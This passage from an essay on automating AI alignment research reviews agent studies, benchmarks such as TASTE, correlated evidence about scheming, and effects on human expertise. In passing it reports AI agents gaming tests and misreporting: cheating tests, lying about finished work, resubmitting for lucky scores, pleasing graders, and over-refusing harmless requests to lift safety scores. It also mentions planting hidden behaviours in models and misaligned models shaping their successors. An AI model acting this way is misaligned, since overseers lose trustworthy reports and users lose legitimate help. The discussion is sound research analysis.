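The winning method in the unrestricted run combined self-distillation with activation steering. Self-distillation trains a model to match the probabilities that a copy of itself gives to each possible next word. Activation steering, a technique from interpretability research, shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. The agents steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy and then trained the original to match the copy. Someone who knew only about training methods or only about interpretability would probably not have thought of this combination.

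These are single runs too, and the last step, from 18.7% to 26.4%, is small enough to be chance. Access to more kinds of technique probably helped on this problem, since the difference between 4.5% and 26.4% is much harder to explain by chance. But people may already have that access, because both techniques are well known in the field and a person could have learned to use either within weeks.

### Larger models

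A more realistic use of these agents would be to have an existing model help align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues tried using Claude Sonnet 5 to help align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 by one index. The early version had received some initial training, including on alignment-relevant data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data for it but could not change the training method.

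In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of data. The best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit of all ten failures, and the released Opus 4.8, with its full training, closes 72%. The winning set contained only about 2,400 examples, which came from simple templates and public data. (The agents working on sycophancy got almost nowhere by changing the data alone, so the importance of the training method must vary from case to case.)

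This is the most impressive result in either study, but it doesn't mean that 2,400 examples can replace Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 picked its winner using the same audit that produced the 65%, so that figure somewhat overstates how well the winner did. The released model's training also has to prevent many problems besides these ten, as Chen and colleagues note in the paper version. They did not test whether the improvement would last through the long reinforcement learning on other tasks that such models usually undergo.

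They also had teams of 12 agents work for a week on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, tackling ten kinds of harmful behavior at once. The agents reduced all ten in both models, but the methods with the highest safety scores made the models refuse harmless requests more often. On the smaller model, the best method that passed every check scored 22 out of 100, while another scored 48 but failed because of these refusals. The researchers had expected this and set a rule in advance that excluded such methods. Without that rule, the agents would have delivered a model that looked much safer mainly because it was less willing to help.

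### Results from other groups

The closest thing to an independent replication is a set of runs by Arcadia Impact's alignment team, described in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Each run used four to six Claude agents for about 16 hours, on tasks the team chose itself. On one task, teaching a model made-up combinations of concepts, scores rose steadily, as they had in Anthropic's studies.

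On another problem, the agents had to plant a hidden behavior in a model that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost at once, so they devised harder tests and used those to improve their methods. The team considers this the most successful run by far. When the team repeated the run, the agents again built harder tests and tried equivalent strategies. This similarity is reassuring about reliability, but it also suggests that running the same model many times won't produce many different ideas.

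The third task was to gather evidence for a claim and write a blog post arguing for it, with an AI judge scoring the drafts. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents had stopped doing research and kept resubmitting in the hope of a lucky score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) explains that such tasks are different because repeated scoring can't teach an agent which hypotheses to consider or what evidence would settle a question.

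Outside alignment, results have been mixed. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave agents no scientific ideas and within weeks had more results in optimization theory and physical science than they could review. In Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), 936 agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewing one another's work. The agents were good at finding mistakes when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas.

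*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test of invention by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. As in Anthropic's studies, the agents could measure their progress. They used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

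This is only one technique, and not an alignment technique, so it doesn't negate the agents' success on the ten failures. But those agents mostly refined published methods, while Epoch AI's agents had to find a new one. They knew about more subjects than any of the people who invented the original technique, but that wasn't enough to solve this problem.

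## How the limit moves to judging and combining results

Automated researchers have done best where people gave them a score to improve. People still had to choose the score, decide whether a higher one meant a safer model, and weigh the result against everything else they knew. When experiments are easy to run, people have more of these judgments to make but can't make them much faster.

As a made-up example, suppose an alignment project takes 100 working days, with 30 spent learning the necessary subjects, 40 carrying out the work and 30 judging the results.

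| Days per project | Learning | Execution | Judging | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 | |
| Learning ten times faster | 3 | 40 | 30 | 73 | 1.4 |
| Learning and execution ten times faster | 3 | 4 | 30 | 37 | 2.7 |
| The same, but judging takes half as long again | 3 | 4 | 45 | 52 | 1.9 |

If AI only relieved the burden of knowledge, projects would go 1.4 times as fast. Faster execution would raise that to 2.7 times. But if judging then took longer, because researchers had to vet claims from subjects they never learned, the speed-up would fall to 1.9 times and judging would take up 87% of the remaining project time. Projects would still be faster than without AI, but judging would now be the main limit. Even if learning and execution took no time, the speed-up would only rise from 1.9 to 2.2 times. Judging would have to more than triple, to 93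 days, before the speed-up disappeared.

Judging could also take more time because there would be more results to judge. Ten people who each work 200 days a year can finish 20 of the original projects, spending 600 of their 2,000 days on judging. If AI let them carry out 200 projects a year, judging them all with the same care would take 6,000 days, three times what the team has. They would have to run far fewer projects than they could, or judge each one much less closely.

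### Which work gets cheap first

Cotton-Barratt distinguishes three types of alignment work: empirical, conceptual and direct. Empirical research is likely to be automated first. It takes nearly the same skills as research on making AI more capable, so he sees little need for a special effort to automate it. AI also does some of the direct work already, such as grading other models' answers during training. Conceptual research, including the design of tests, will probably take longer to automate.

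This order could cause trouble. Cotton-Barratt thinks people might become better at designing training that produces aligned systems than at measuring how aligned the results are. Agents that optimize the best available measure could then do more harm than developers who follow their best guess about training. He also thinks good automation of conceptual research would nearly be enough, because the agents doing it could prepare the other two types of work. Direct work alone might produce a safe system, but it would be hard to be confident that the system was safe, and developers would have to ask with each new generation of models whether the old methods still worked.

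In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people check it. In "number-go-up" work, they only ask whether a clear measurement improved. In "normal science", such as biology, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. In what he calls conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal proofs help much, so people have to rely on thinking, as they do in philosophy and in forecasting the distant future. People have a much weaker record of reaching agreement in this kind of research.

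Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research looks like normal science, so he is hopeful about automating it. Test design is partly like this. Researchers could train one model to conceal what it knows, leave another alone, and see whether a new test for concealment tells them apart. That experiment would show whether the test catches concealment produced by deliberate training. Researchers would still have to judge whether it would also catch a model that had learned to conceal things by itself.

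### Errors that get past reviewers

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of AISI, makes the most detailed case that judging could go wrong. It imagines a series of AI agents, in which each generation works with people to study the next. Their final product is an overall safety assessment, a combined estimate from all the evidence of how likely the next agent is to be safe. The paper sets aside the possibility that agents sabotage the research. Its worry is that honest work could produce an assessment that is convincing and wrong, and the argument has five steps:

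1. Producing the assessment involves hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement errs systematically. A vague task isn't necessarily hard to supervise. Few people could say precisely what makes a picture show a bus, but nearly everyone recognizes one.
2. Nobody can safely measure the alignment of a very capable system directly, because that would mean putting it where it could do serious harm and watching. Researchers have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty, probes of internal activity and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the real system.
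3. Someone has to combine the proxies into one estimate, although the studies behind them share methods and assumptions and so may be wrong together.
4. Agents that learn from human approval will learn to satisfy flawed judgement, so some of their errors will survive human review.
5. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. In alignment, an overconfident assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

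Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in agents' research may be harder to catch than errors in people's research. Training pushes agents towards work that looks right to people, so the mistakes that remain are mostly the ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that no human would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes. Agents produce so many studies that the connections between studies become hard to trace. Finally, a method for aligning systems far more capable than people may depend on arguments that no person can follow.

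Human researchers also write to please reviewers, as the paper acknowledges, so the first of these is a difference of degree. The evidence about current models is indirect. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of attempts. These figures show that agents misbehave on hard tasks, but they include only the misbehavior that somebody caught.

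Measuring undetected errors requires problems whose answers someone already knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that are easy for a specialist to check but hard for anyone else, and research that people completed after the agents' training data ends. They also propose having one team tell an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Until such experiments have results, the claim that agents' errors are harder to catch than people's is a plausible prediction.

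The fifth step of the argument is the most contentious. Physics recovered well from the widespread belief that light travels through an invisible "aether", which physicists held until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. Alignment researchers could also recover from a wrong assessment if Garriga-Alonso is right that no new model will be far enough ahead of the last to take over. But if Hubinger is right, a misaligned model might already be helping to design its successor by the time researchers noticed the mistake.

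### Ten papers that share an assumption

In one of the paper's examples, ten studies each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of how models behave. The made-up numbers below show how misleading this shared assumption could be.

Suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming. Each study reports a test that an honest model always passes. There is a 10% chance that the theory behind the test is wrong, in which case a scheming model always passes too. If the theory is right, a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing. A scheming model therefore has a 55% chance of passing any one test.

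The model passes all ten. Someone who treats the studies as independent will calculate that a scheming model had a 0.55^10 chance of doing that, or 0.25%. But the theory is either right for all ten tests or wrong for all ten, so the true chance is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^10 ≈ 10.1%

| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if the tests were independent | Chance of scheming given the shared theory |
|---|---|---|
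| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

After ten tests the real risk is about 1 in 40 (2.5%), although the simple calculation gives 1 in 1,600. No individual study contains a mistake. Ninety more tests of the same kind would hardly reduce the risk, because they can't show that the theory itself is right. One extra test that is just as fallible but doesn't depend on the theory would reduce it to 1.4%.

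Making research easier to produce therefore adds little safety unless the research is also varied, and the teams of agents in Anthropic's August study tended to converge on one family of methods. The connections between studies can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, for instance, every study that had ruled this out would fail at the same time.

Safety engineers can partly address this by drawing a network of the evidence that shows which conclusions depend on which assumptions, and calculating probabilities from it. But the network can only include connections that somebody has noticed. Using an agent to pick a few key studies would simplify the calculation, but the assessment would depend on the agent's judgement about which studies matter.

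### Why combining results takes breadth

Noticing a shared assumption can require knowledge of several specialties. Suppose three studies test whether the same model is concealing knowledge of biology. In one, a probe detects no sign of the correct answers in the model's internal activity. In another, a short training run on a few dozen answers doesn't raise the model's score on the other questions. In the third, the model does equally well whether the stakes are high or low.

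The probe and the training run could both fail for the same reason if the model stores information in a form that simple methods can't reach. An interpretability researcher knows what a simple probe can miss, and a training specialist knows what a short run can miss. Someone has to understand both to see that the two studies may miss the same thing and so shouldn't count as independent evidence.

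The six kinds of expertise in the original concealment example form 15 pairs. A person who has two of them can check one pair for shared assumptions, and a person who has three can check three pairs. Specialists can cover more pairs by talking to one another, if they know what to ask. Checking every pair isn't always enough, though. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do.

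In Jones's model, a team only has to cover the circle of knowledge, so its members' expertise needn't overlap as it must when they combine evidence from different fields. An AI assistant that lets an interpretability researcher run a statistical study without learning statistics adds to the results that need combining, but doesn't give anyone an understanding of both fields. The burden of knowledge can therefore disappear from individual projects and return when somebody has to decide what their results show together.

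AI models are obvious candidates for this work because they know something about all the subjects involved, but they would also need good judgement to do it well.

### How well people and models judge proposals

The most direct evidence on judgement in alignment comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark for judging which of two safety research proposals is better. An AI system wrote 135 proposals, using questions drawn mostly from projects in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

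At first, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion.

Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from such confident judgements, keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the chosen answer on 77% of these 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and the other models scored close enough to 50% that they may have done no better than chance.

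Two of the models near 50%, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the best on general tests of AI agents, so skill at other tasks doesn't guarantee this kind of judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, sees a gap between intelligence and judgement in a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he describes it as very intelligent but bad at working out what a user wants, and good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

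Part of the models' difficulty with TASTE may be easy to fix. They gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. Its overall score implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Removing the question improved models' scores on those pairs by 17 percentage points. Fable 5's score also rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer.

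A commenter on *TASTE* noted that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and that the models couldn't search the web. The benchmark measures agreement with the researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to good research. A model with better judgement than the researchers would therefore lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

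The researchers' low agreement may matter more than the models' scores. Baig and colleagues studied recordings of the discussions to find out what caused the disagreements.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases | 23% |
| Different views of what makes a proposal valuable | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
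| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Not knowing earlier work, the narrowest kind of missing knowledge, explains only 9%. But some of the differing expectations may also come from differences in what the researchers had studied, because they sometimes judged proposals outside their own areas. Baig and colleagues recommend keeping future judges within their narrower areas of expertise, which should produce more reliable answers about interpretability or about oversight. But a funder with money for one project has to compare an interpretability proposal with an oversight proposal, which judges who stay within their specialties can't do.

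Work in other fields suggests that AI's judgement is weakest at choosing what is worth doing. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on a narrower skill, experimental taste. Hall and Myers cite an analysis of that skill in which AI had already passed an expert baseline.

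*IdeaTaste* (2026) locates the weakness somewhat differently. It compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what human researchers went on to publish in four areas of computer science. The models identified the directions researchers were pursuing more easily than the concrete approaches those researchers chose. Experts who reviewed the work without knowing who wrote it rated the AI proposals closest to human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected chance of success. A reader who judged the proposals by their polish would therefore overrate them. But the experts noticed the difference, so these weaknesses are not yet the undetectable kind that Bowkis and colleagues fear.

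### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics shows how much faster research can go when results are easy to judge. In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that dates from 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the proof came via Claude and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Models also write ordinary proofs that are convincing but false, so without a checker, mathematicians would have to examine each one themselves.

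With a checker, it doesn't matter whether a proof is too long or too strange for people to follow, or whether the model that wrote it is good at pleasing reviewers. A hundred copies of the same model can't all be wrong in a way that Lean accepts, short of a bug in Lean itself. In the example at the start of this section, if a checker cut judging from 30 days to 3, the whole project would take 10 days and the speed-up would be the full tenfold. (Mathematicians would still have to decide which theorems were worth proving.)

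People still have to check that a formal statement means what they intend. This is fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is short and mathematicians agreed on it long ago. But nobody knows how to write "this model will not deceive its users" in a form that a computer could prove. If researchers instead proved something about a simplified version of the system, people would still have to judge whether the simplification was fair.

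Alignment has no checker, so researchers use benchmarks, automated audits such as Petri, probes, deliberately misaligned models to practice on, and expert opinion. With each of these, they can answer only a narrower question than the one people care about. Mathematicians usually have a precise statement before they search for a proof, whereas working out what to measure is a large part of alignment research and the part people find hardest to delegate.

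### Could judging become cheaper too?

One hopeful reply is that checking research usually takes less effort than producing it. Carlsmith points out that anyone who thinks people could solve alignment without AI must also think people can recognize good alignment research. But researchers usually know something about how a colleague works, such as that the colleague is trying to find the truth and not just to impress them. They have less evidence of this kind about an AI system, so they have to examine its output more closely. Researchers also disagree about which existing human work is good.

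How long checking takes depends on what the researcher needs to confirm. If an assistant reports that an analysis wrongly treats repeated answers as independent, the researcher can verify the problem in minutes, but if it reports no problems, they can't be sure without going through the analysis themselves. Carlsmith suggests that people could review automated research as it proceeds and intervene only when they find something wrong, so that they needn't slow down every step. This would not protect against errors that reviewers can't detect.

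AI could also help with the judging, an approach called scalable oversight. In debate, two AI systems argue about whether a study is sound, and a person only has to decide the point their disagreement depends on. Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles to using such methods for safety assessments. Some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgements, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a real one. Existing methods also have no good way to recombine answers that are uncertain and correlated, which was the problem with the ten papers. Carlsmith also doubts that these methods could enable ordinary online workers to evaluate new research in string theory.

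Developers might instead train AI on judgements that people can check and hope that the skill carries over. For example, they could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then ask it to design a better test. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model will learn to predict the wrong thing. Alignment is also a young field, so AI has few examples of excellent work to learn from and few experts to give it feedback.

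Carlsmith thinks automated researchers can help here by running a huge number of experiments on oversight methods. This seems right for methods that researchers can test against known answers. One such test would be the exercise with planted errors, done with and without an AI assistant. If the errors spanned several studies, the exercise would also show whether AI can supply the breadth needed to combine results. The near-chance scores on TASTE don't settle this, because finding a specific flaw is a different skill from ranking proposals.

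Clearer reports would help, but less. Misreading and confusing text caused 23% of the disagreements in TASTE, and better writing might remove most of those. It would do little about the 44% that came from different expectations and values. Bowkis and colleagues propose a more ambitious method called "compactification", in which an agent would replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture what the field had learned. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its accuracy would measure how good the condensed version was.

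A compactification could directly reduce the burden of knowledge by giving people much less to read and fewer correlations to untangle. But the score rewards faithfulness to the original research, so if all the original studies depended on the same mistaken theory, even a perfect compactification would lead readers to the same mistaken conclusions.

The remaining reply is that researchers can turn vague problems into measurable ones. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) urges the field to build many more safety benchmarks for AI agents to work on. One suggestion is auditing games, which have a correct answer because one team plants a flaw in a model for another to find. People would still choose what to measure, work out which dangers matter and interpret surprising results, but they would have more time to do so. frmsaul accepts that some problems are hard to turn into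 benchmarks, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

This is the most promising of the replies, because people can judge a benchmark once and use it many times. Suppose a good benchmark takes 300 days to design and then cuts judging from 45 days to 10 on each of 100 projects. Each project then needs 7 days for learning and execution, 10 for judging and 3 for its share of the design work. The total is 20 days, a fifth of the time it takes without AI.

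However, a bad benchmark would mislead all 100 projects at once. Chen and colleagues note that their study used an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", to judge whether a fix worked. But fallible humans chose the benchmarks, and a method that did very well on one test of hidden instructions barely helped on another. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually design the measures as well as optimize them, and any flaw in such a measure would then affect every study that used it.

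## What happens to human expertise and the variety of research

People learn to judge AI's work partly by doing that work themselves. If AI does it instead, the next generation of researchers may not be able to judge it well, even if today's researchers can. Relying on the same few AI systems could also lead researchers towards the same few approaches. Both effects would build up over years, so early gains in speed could hide them.

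### Learning by doing the work

*The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), Ergosphere's essay about AI agents and scientific work, describes a new professor who gives a doctoral student a project that the professor could finish in a month or two, and expects the student to take a year. In the essay, the main purpose of that year is to train the student. If an agent finished the project in a week, the professor would have the result sooner, but the student could miss the training.

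Much of that training is in tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to write down. *The uncritical adoption of AI in science is alarming*, a May 2026 comment in Nature, gives examples such as knowing what counts as reasonable data or whether a result fits the existing literature. It warns that if AI replaces entry-level work, the next generation may lack the knowledge it needs to supervise AI. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) call this "capacity depletion" in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*.

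Technology Policy Institute's *Preserving the Bottom Rung* describes a researcher who noticed that an analysis by Claude looked wrong and asked whether Claude had removed stray spaces around the text entries, which it hadn't. The researcher knew to ask only because they had spent decades making similar mistakes.

### Experiments on learning with AI

In several experiments, some people used AI while they learned, and everyone then took a test without it. The table draws on a review of this evidence in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) and on two of the experiments, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) and *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026).

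| Learners | Kind of AI help | Later results without AI, compared with learners who had no AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 high-school maths students | Chatbot that gave answers | 17% lower exam scores |
| Same trial | Chatbot that gave hints | No detectable loss |
| 52 software engineers learning a new code library | Coding assistant | 50% on a quiz, against 67% |
| 120 people | Unrestricted chatbot | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
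| 55 programming students | ChatGPT | 45% could accurately recall a line of their own code after two days, against 65% |
| 211 undergraduates learning a technical topic | Any AI tool, in a fixed time | 0.28 standard deviations higher, and 0.21 higher a week later |

The kind of help seems to explain much of the apparent contradiction between these results. The maths trial gives the best evidence, because students were randomly assigned to get answers or hints. Hints helped more in the short run, raising practice scores by 127% while students had the chatbots, compared with 48% for answers.

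How much people learn with AI also depends on how long they spend on the task. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone up to 35 minutes to study a topic such as gene editing and write an essay. Students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. In ordinary work, people may prefer to finish early. On one task in the programming experiment, students with AI took 5.9 minutes and the others took 11.4, which may partly explain why the students with AI remembered less. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the software engineers learned less with AI even though they didn't save a significant amount of time.

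Students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in essays 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI. A week later, their unaided essays were no better. But only about six students used AI only in this way, and they chose to. Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same tool. In four of them, hints, structured prompts, written guidance or compulsory note-taking raised later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

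Withholding help doesn't always work, though. Fan describes a semester-long trial of 329 students in which novices who got only prompts to reflect on their work often didn't know what to do with them. Feedback that combined such prompts with direct suggestions led to more revisions.

Most of these experiments are short and involve students, whereas learning to do research takes years. A trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms comes closer to professional training. Some of the lawyers had AI for three months, and Autor's registration of the trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, specifies that they would also be trained to use it. The Signal, a newsletter, reports that when they later worked unaided, they scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than lawyers who hadn't had AI. Senior lawyers gained 0.45, while juniors had more good results but also more poor ones. If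 alignment researchers are similar, people with good judgement could keep improving with AI while some newcomers never develop that judgement.

### Which skills people still need

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more. Defenders of AI point out that calculators didn't end mathematical reasoning. Castellacci and colleagues reply that a calculator takes over one narrow procedure, while generative AI can take over the writing, analysis and forming of hypotheses that make up doctoral training. Calculators are also almost never wrong, so their users don't need to catch mistakes.

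A skill is therefore worth keeping if people need it to notice errors that nothing else would reveal. It probably doesn't matter if engineers forget a line of their own code, because they can look it up. But they need to be able to diagnose errors in code, and Nature's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) reports that the engineers who had used AI did particularly badly on questions about this. In the concealment example, a researcher can safely forget the commands for fitting a probe, but needs to remember that further training can make an existing probe unreliable.

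Experienced people can lose skills too. Nature describes a group of Polish endoscopists, who had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies, who began using an AI tool that flags precancerous growths. Before they had the tool, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after it arrived, they found one in only 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. This is a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the patients might explain part of the fall. If the tool were always available, the lost skill would matter mainly for catching growths that the tool misses.

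Nobody has measured such losses among alignment researchers, so their effect on the field can only be inferred. Suppose 30 of 600 researchers can spot a particular kind of mistake that crosses specialties. The field then doubles, but only six of the 600 newcomers learn to spot it. Although nobody has lost the skill, each person who has it must now check the work of about 33 researchers instead of 20, and AI may have multiplied how much each researcher produces.

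The damage would also appear late. If newcomers take four years to become mentors, those who learn too little in 2026 won't supervise others until 2030. By then, AI may judge research well enough that the loss doesn't matter. If not, the field would have too few people able to judge research when there was the most of it to evaluate.

AI tutoring might instead shorten training, as Contractor and Reyes's results suggest. In their experiment, one session of study without AI raised test scores by 1.02 standard deviations, and access to AI added 0.28, or about 27%. If the same held for research training, tutoring could make up for losing about a fifth of a newcomer's practice, but not half of it. That is a big extrapolation from 35 minutes of study. There is some support from law students, who did better later without AI if they had used it early in a task, according to the American Arbitration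 Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*

Shorter training may also make people less willing to teach. Kellogg Insight (2026) describes an economic model in which AI lets junior lawyers start more advanced work and finish their training sooner. This reduces their long-term value to the firm, which could make firms less keen to train them. Alignment research is already short of mentors. If the same thing happened there, newcomers could learn faster but find fewer people willing to take them on.

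Mentors can't tell from AI-assisted work alone whether a newcomer has learned anything. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Some practised with AI and others let it replace practice, and both could produce the same AI-assisted output. Yao's results are consistent with the idea that in-person contests without AI admit the first group and screen out the second. A fellowship could do something similar by giving the exercise with planted errors at the beginning and end, and banning AI only for those two tests.

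### What 41 million papers show

The best-known evidence on variety is Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026. They examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, from 1980 to 2025, and used a language model to identify the 310,957 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't. But AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics, and papers building on the same AI study engaged with one another 22% less.

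To measure range, Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, which serve as coordinates. Papers on similar topics have similar coordinates. They then took random batches of AI papers and of other papers, and calculated each batch's *knowledge extent*, the distance from its centre to its farthest paper:

knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of a paper and c is the average position of the batch. If three papers lie at distances of 3, 5 and 9 from the centre, the extent is 9. A single unusual paper can therefore determine a batch's extent, but Hao and colleagues compared medians over 1,000 batches in each field. AI papers had the smaller extent in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. They also clustered around fewer topics by a second measure, entropy.

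So the difference is real, but it is between papers that use AI and papers that don't, not a fall over time in the range of science. Papers that use telescopes also cover fewer topics than other papers, but telescopes haven't narrowed science. AI would narrow science as a whole only if it drew people away from other topics or stopped them from starting on new ones. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cluster where data are plentiful. AI may be pulling researchers towards those topics, or the people already working on them may have had more use for it.

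Selection could also explain some of the higher output. Papers are the only record of who used AI, so people who publish more have more chances to be counted as users. If every paper had a 1 in 50 chance of using AI, regardless of who wrote it, someone with 15 papers would have a 26% chance of having at least one that did, and someone with five would have a 10% chance. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, so selection is less likely to explain all of it. They acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

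The 22% figure measures how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite each other. Hao and colleagues interpret the lower rate for AI work as a sign of "lonely crowds" of researchers who study popular topics without interacting. But the papers that build on an AI study cover slightly more varied topics than those that build on other studies. A heart researcher and a geologist who cite the same image-recognition paper have little reason to cite each other.

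Most of the data concern older kinds of AI. The most common methods include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which sort data or recognize patterns in it but can't hold a conversation. The data cover 45 years, only a little over two of them after ChatGPT's release, although the limited data from those years show similar patterns. The study would count a biologist who used a chatbot to write code as not using AI if neither the paper's title nor its abstract mentioned it. The study also leaves out computer science and mathematics, the fields closest to alignment.

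AlphaFold, a newer tool, has had the opposite effect on protein research. Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that after AlphaFold predicted proteins' shapes, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins that had one. This fits Hao and colleagues' finding about data, since AlphaFold supplied the missing data. Whether a tool draws researchers towards well-studied topics or away from them may depend on whether it only analyses existing data or fills gaps in it.

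Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, puts more blame on institutions that reward safe projects and frequent papers, since AI lets scientists produce more of both. If these incentives are the cause, AI would strengthen the drift towards easy problems that Wentworth sees in alignment, but changing the tools wouldn't stop it.

Hao and colleagues also found that teams on AI papers had 31% fewer junior scientists, an average of 1.99 compared with 2.89 on other papers. They had only 11% fewer established scientists. The expected time before juniors led their first project was 7.3 years for those who used AI and 8.7 for those who didn't. Juniors who used AI may have learned faster, or smaller teams may have let them lead before they had learned as much. If alignment teams changed in the same way, they would have fewer places for junior researchers, though those who got in might lead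 sooner.

### Specialists who share an adviser

A simulation can show how shared advice might narrow a field, without the selection effects that complicate real data. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, August 2026) simulates 100 researchers working on the same problem. Each research strategy consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to use a particular method, and the value of each choice depends on several others. The researchers are specialists who can explore only some of the choices alone. AI can advise on ten of the 20.

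In each round, a researcher does one of three things:

- copy the strategy of a more successful neighbour;
- change one choice within their own specialty;
- ask the AI, which recommends the ten AI-related choices of whoever is currently doing best.

Researchers adopt a change only if it improves their results, but the advice can still fail because it ignores the other ten choices. For example, the leading team's probe might work well because they fit it after training ends. A team that keeps training its model would then gain nothing from copying only the probe.

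Sharing one adviser reduced the variety of strategies by 25% on average. Whether this did harm depended on how separable the problem was. In the main simulations, the value of each choice depended on that choice and nine others. When at least eight of these ten choices belonged to the same half of the problem, light or moderate use of AI improved the final results. When seven or fewer did, AI made little difference at best, and heavy use made results worse.

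The effect also depended on how specialized the researchers were. AI sped up early progress for everyone. Researchers who could explore only five of the 20 choices kept a small part of that gain on separable problems. Those who could explore 15 had more to lose by giving up their own exploration, and their early gain often turned into a loss because everyone settled too soon on a strategy that was good but not the best. The narrowest experts therefore benefited most from shared advice, as one would hope if AI relieves the burden of knowledge.

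Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, the AI copied a random member of the top 10% instead of the single best researcher, but this helped only on separable problems. In the other, the AI recommended the one change that would most improve each researcher's strategy. This helped on all kinds of problems and, with light use, kept strategies as varied as they were without AI. Results improved further when researchers focused on choices the AI couldn't advise on.

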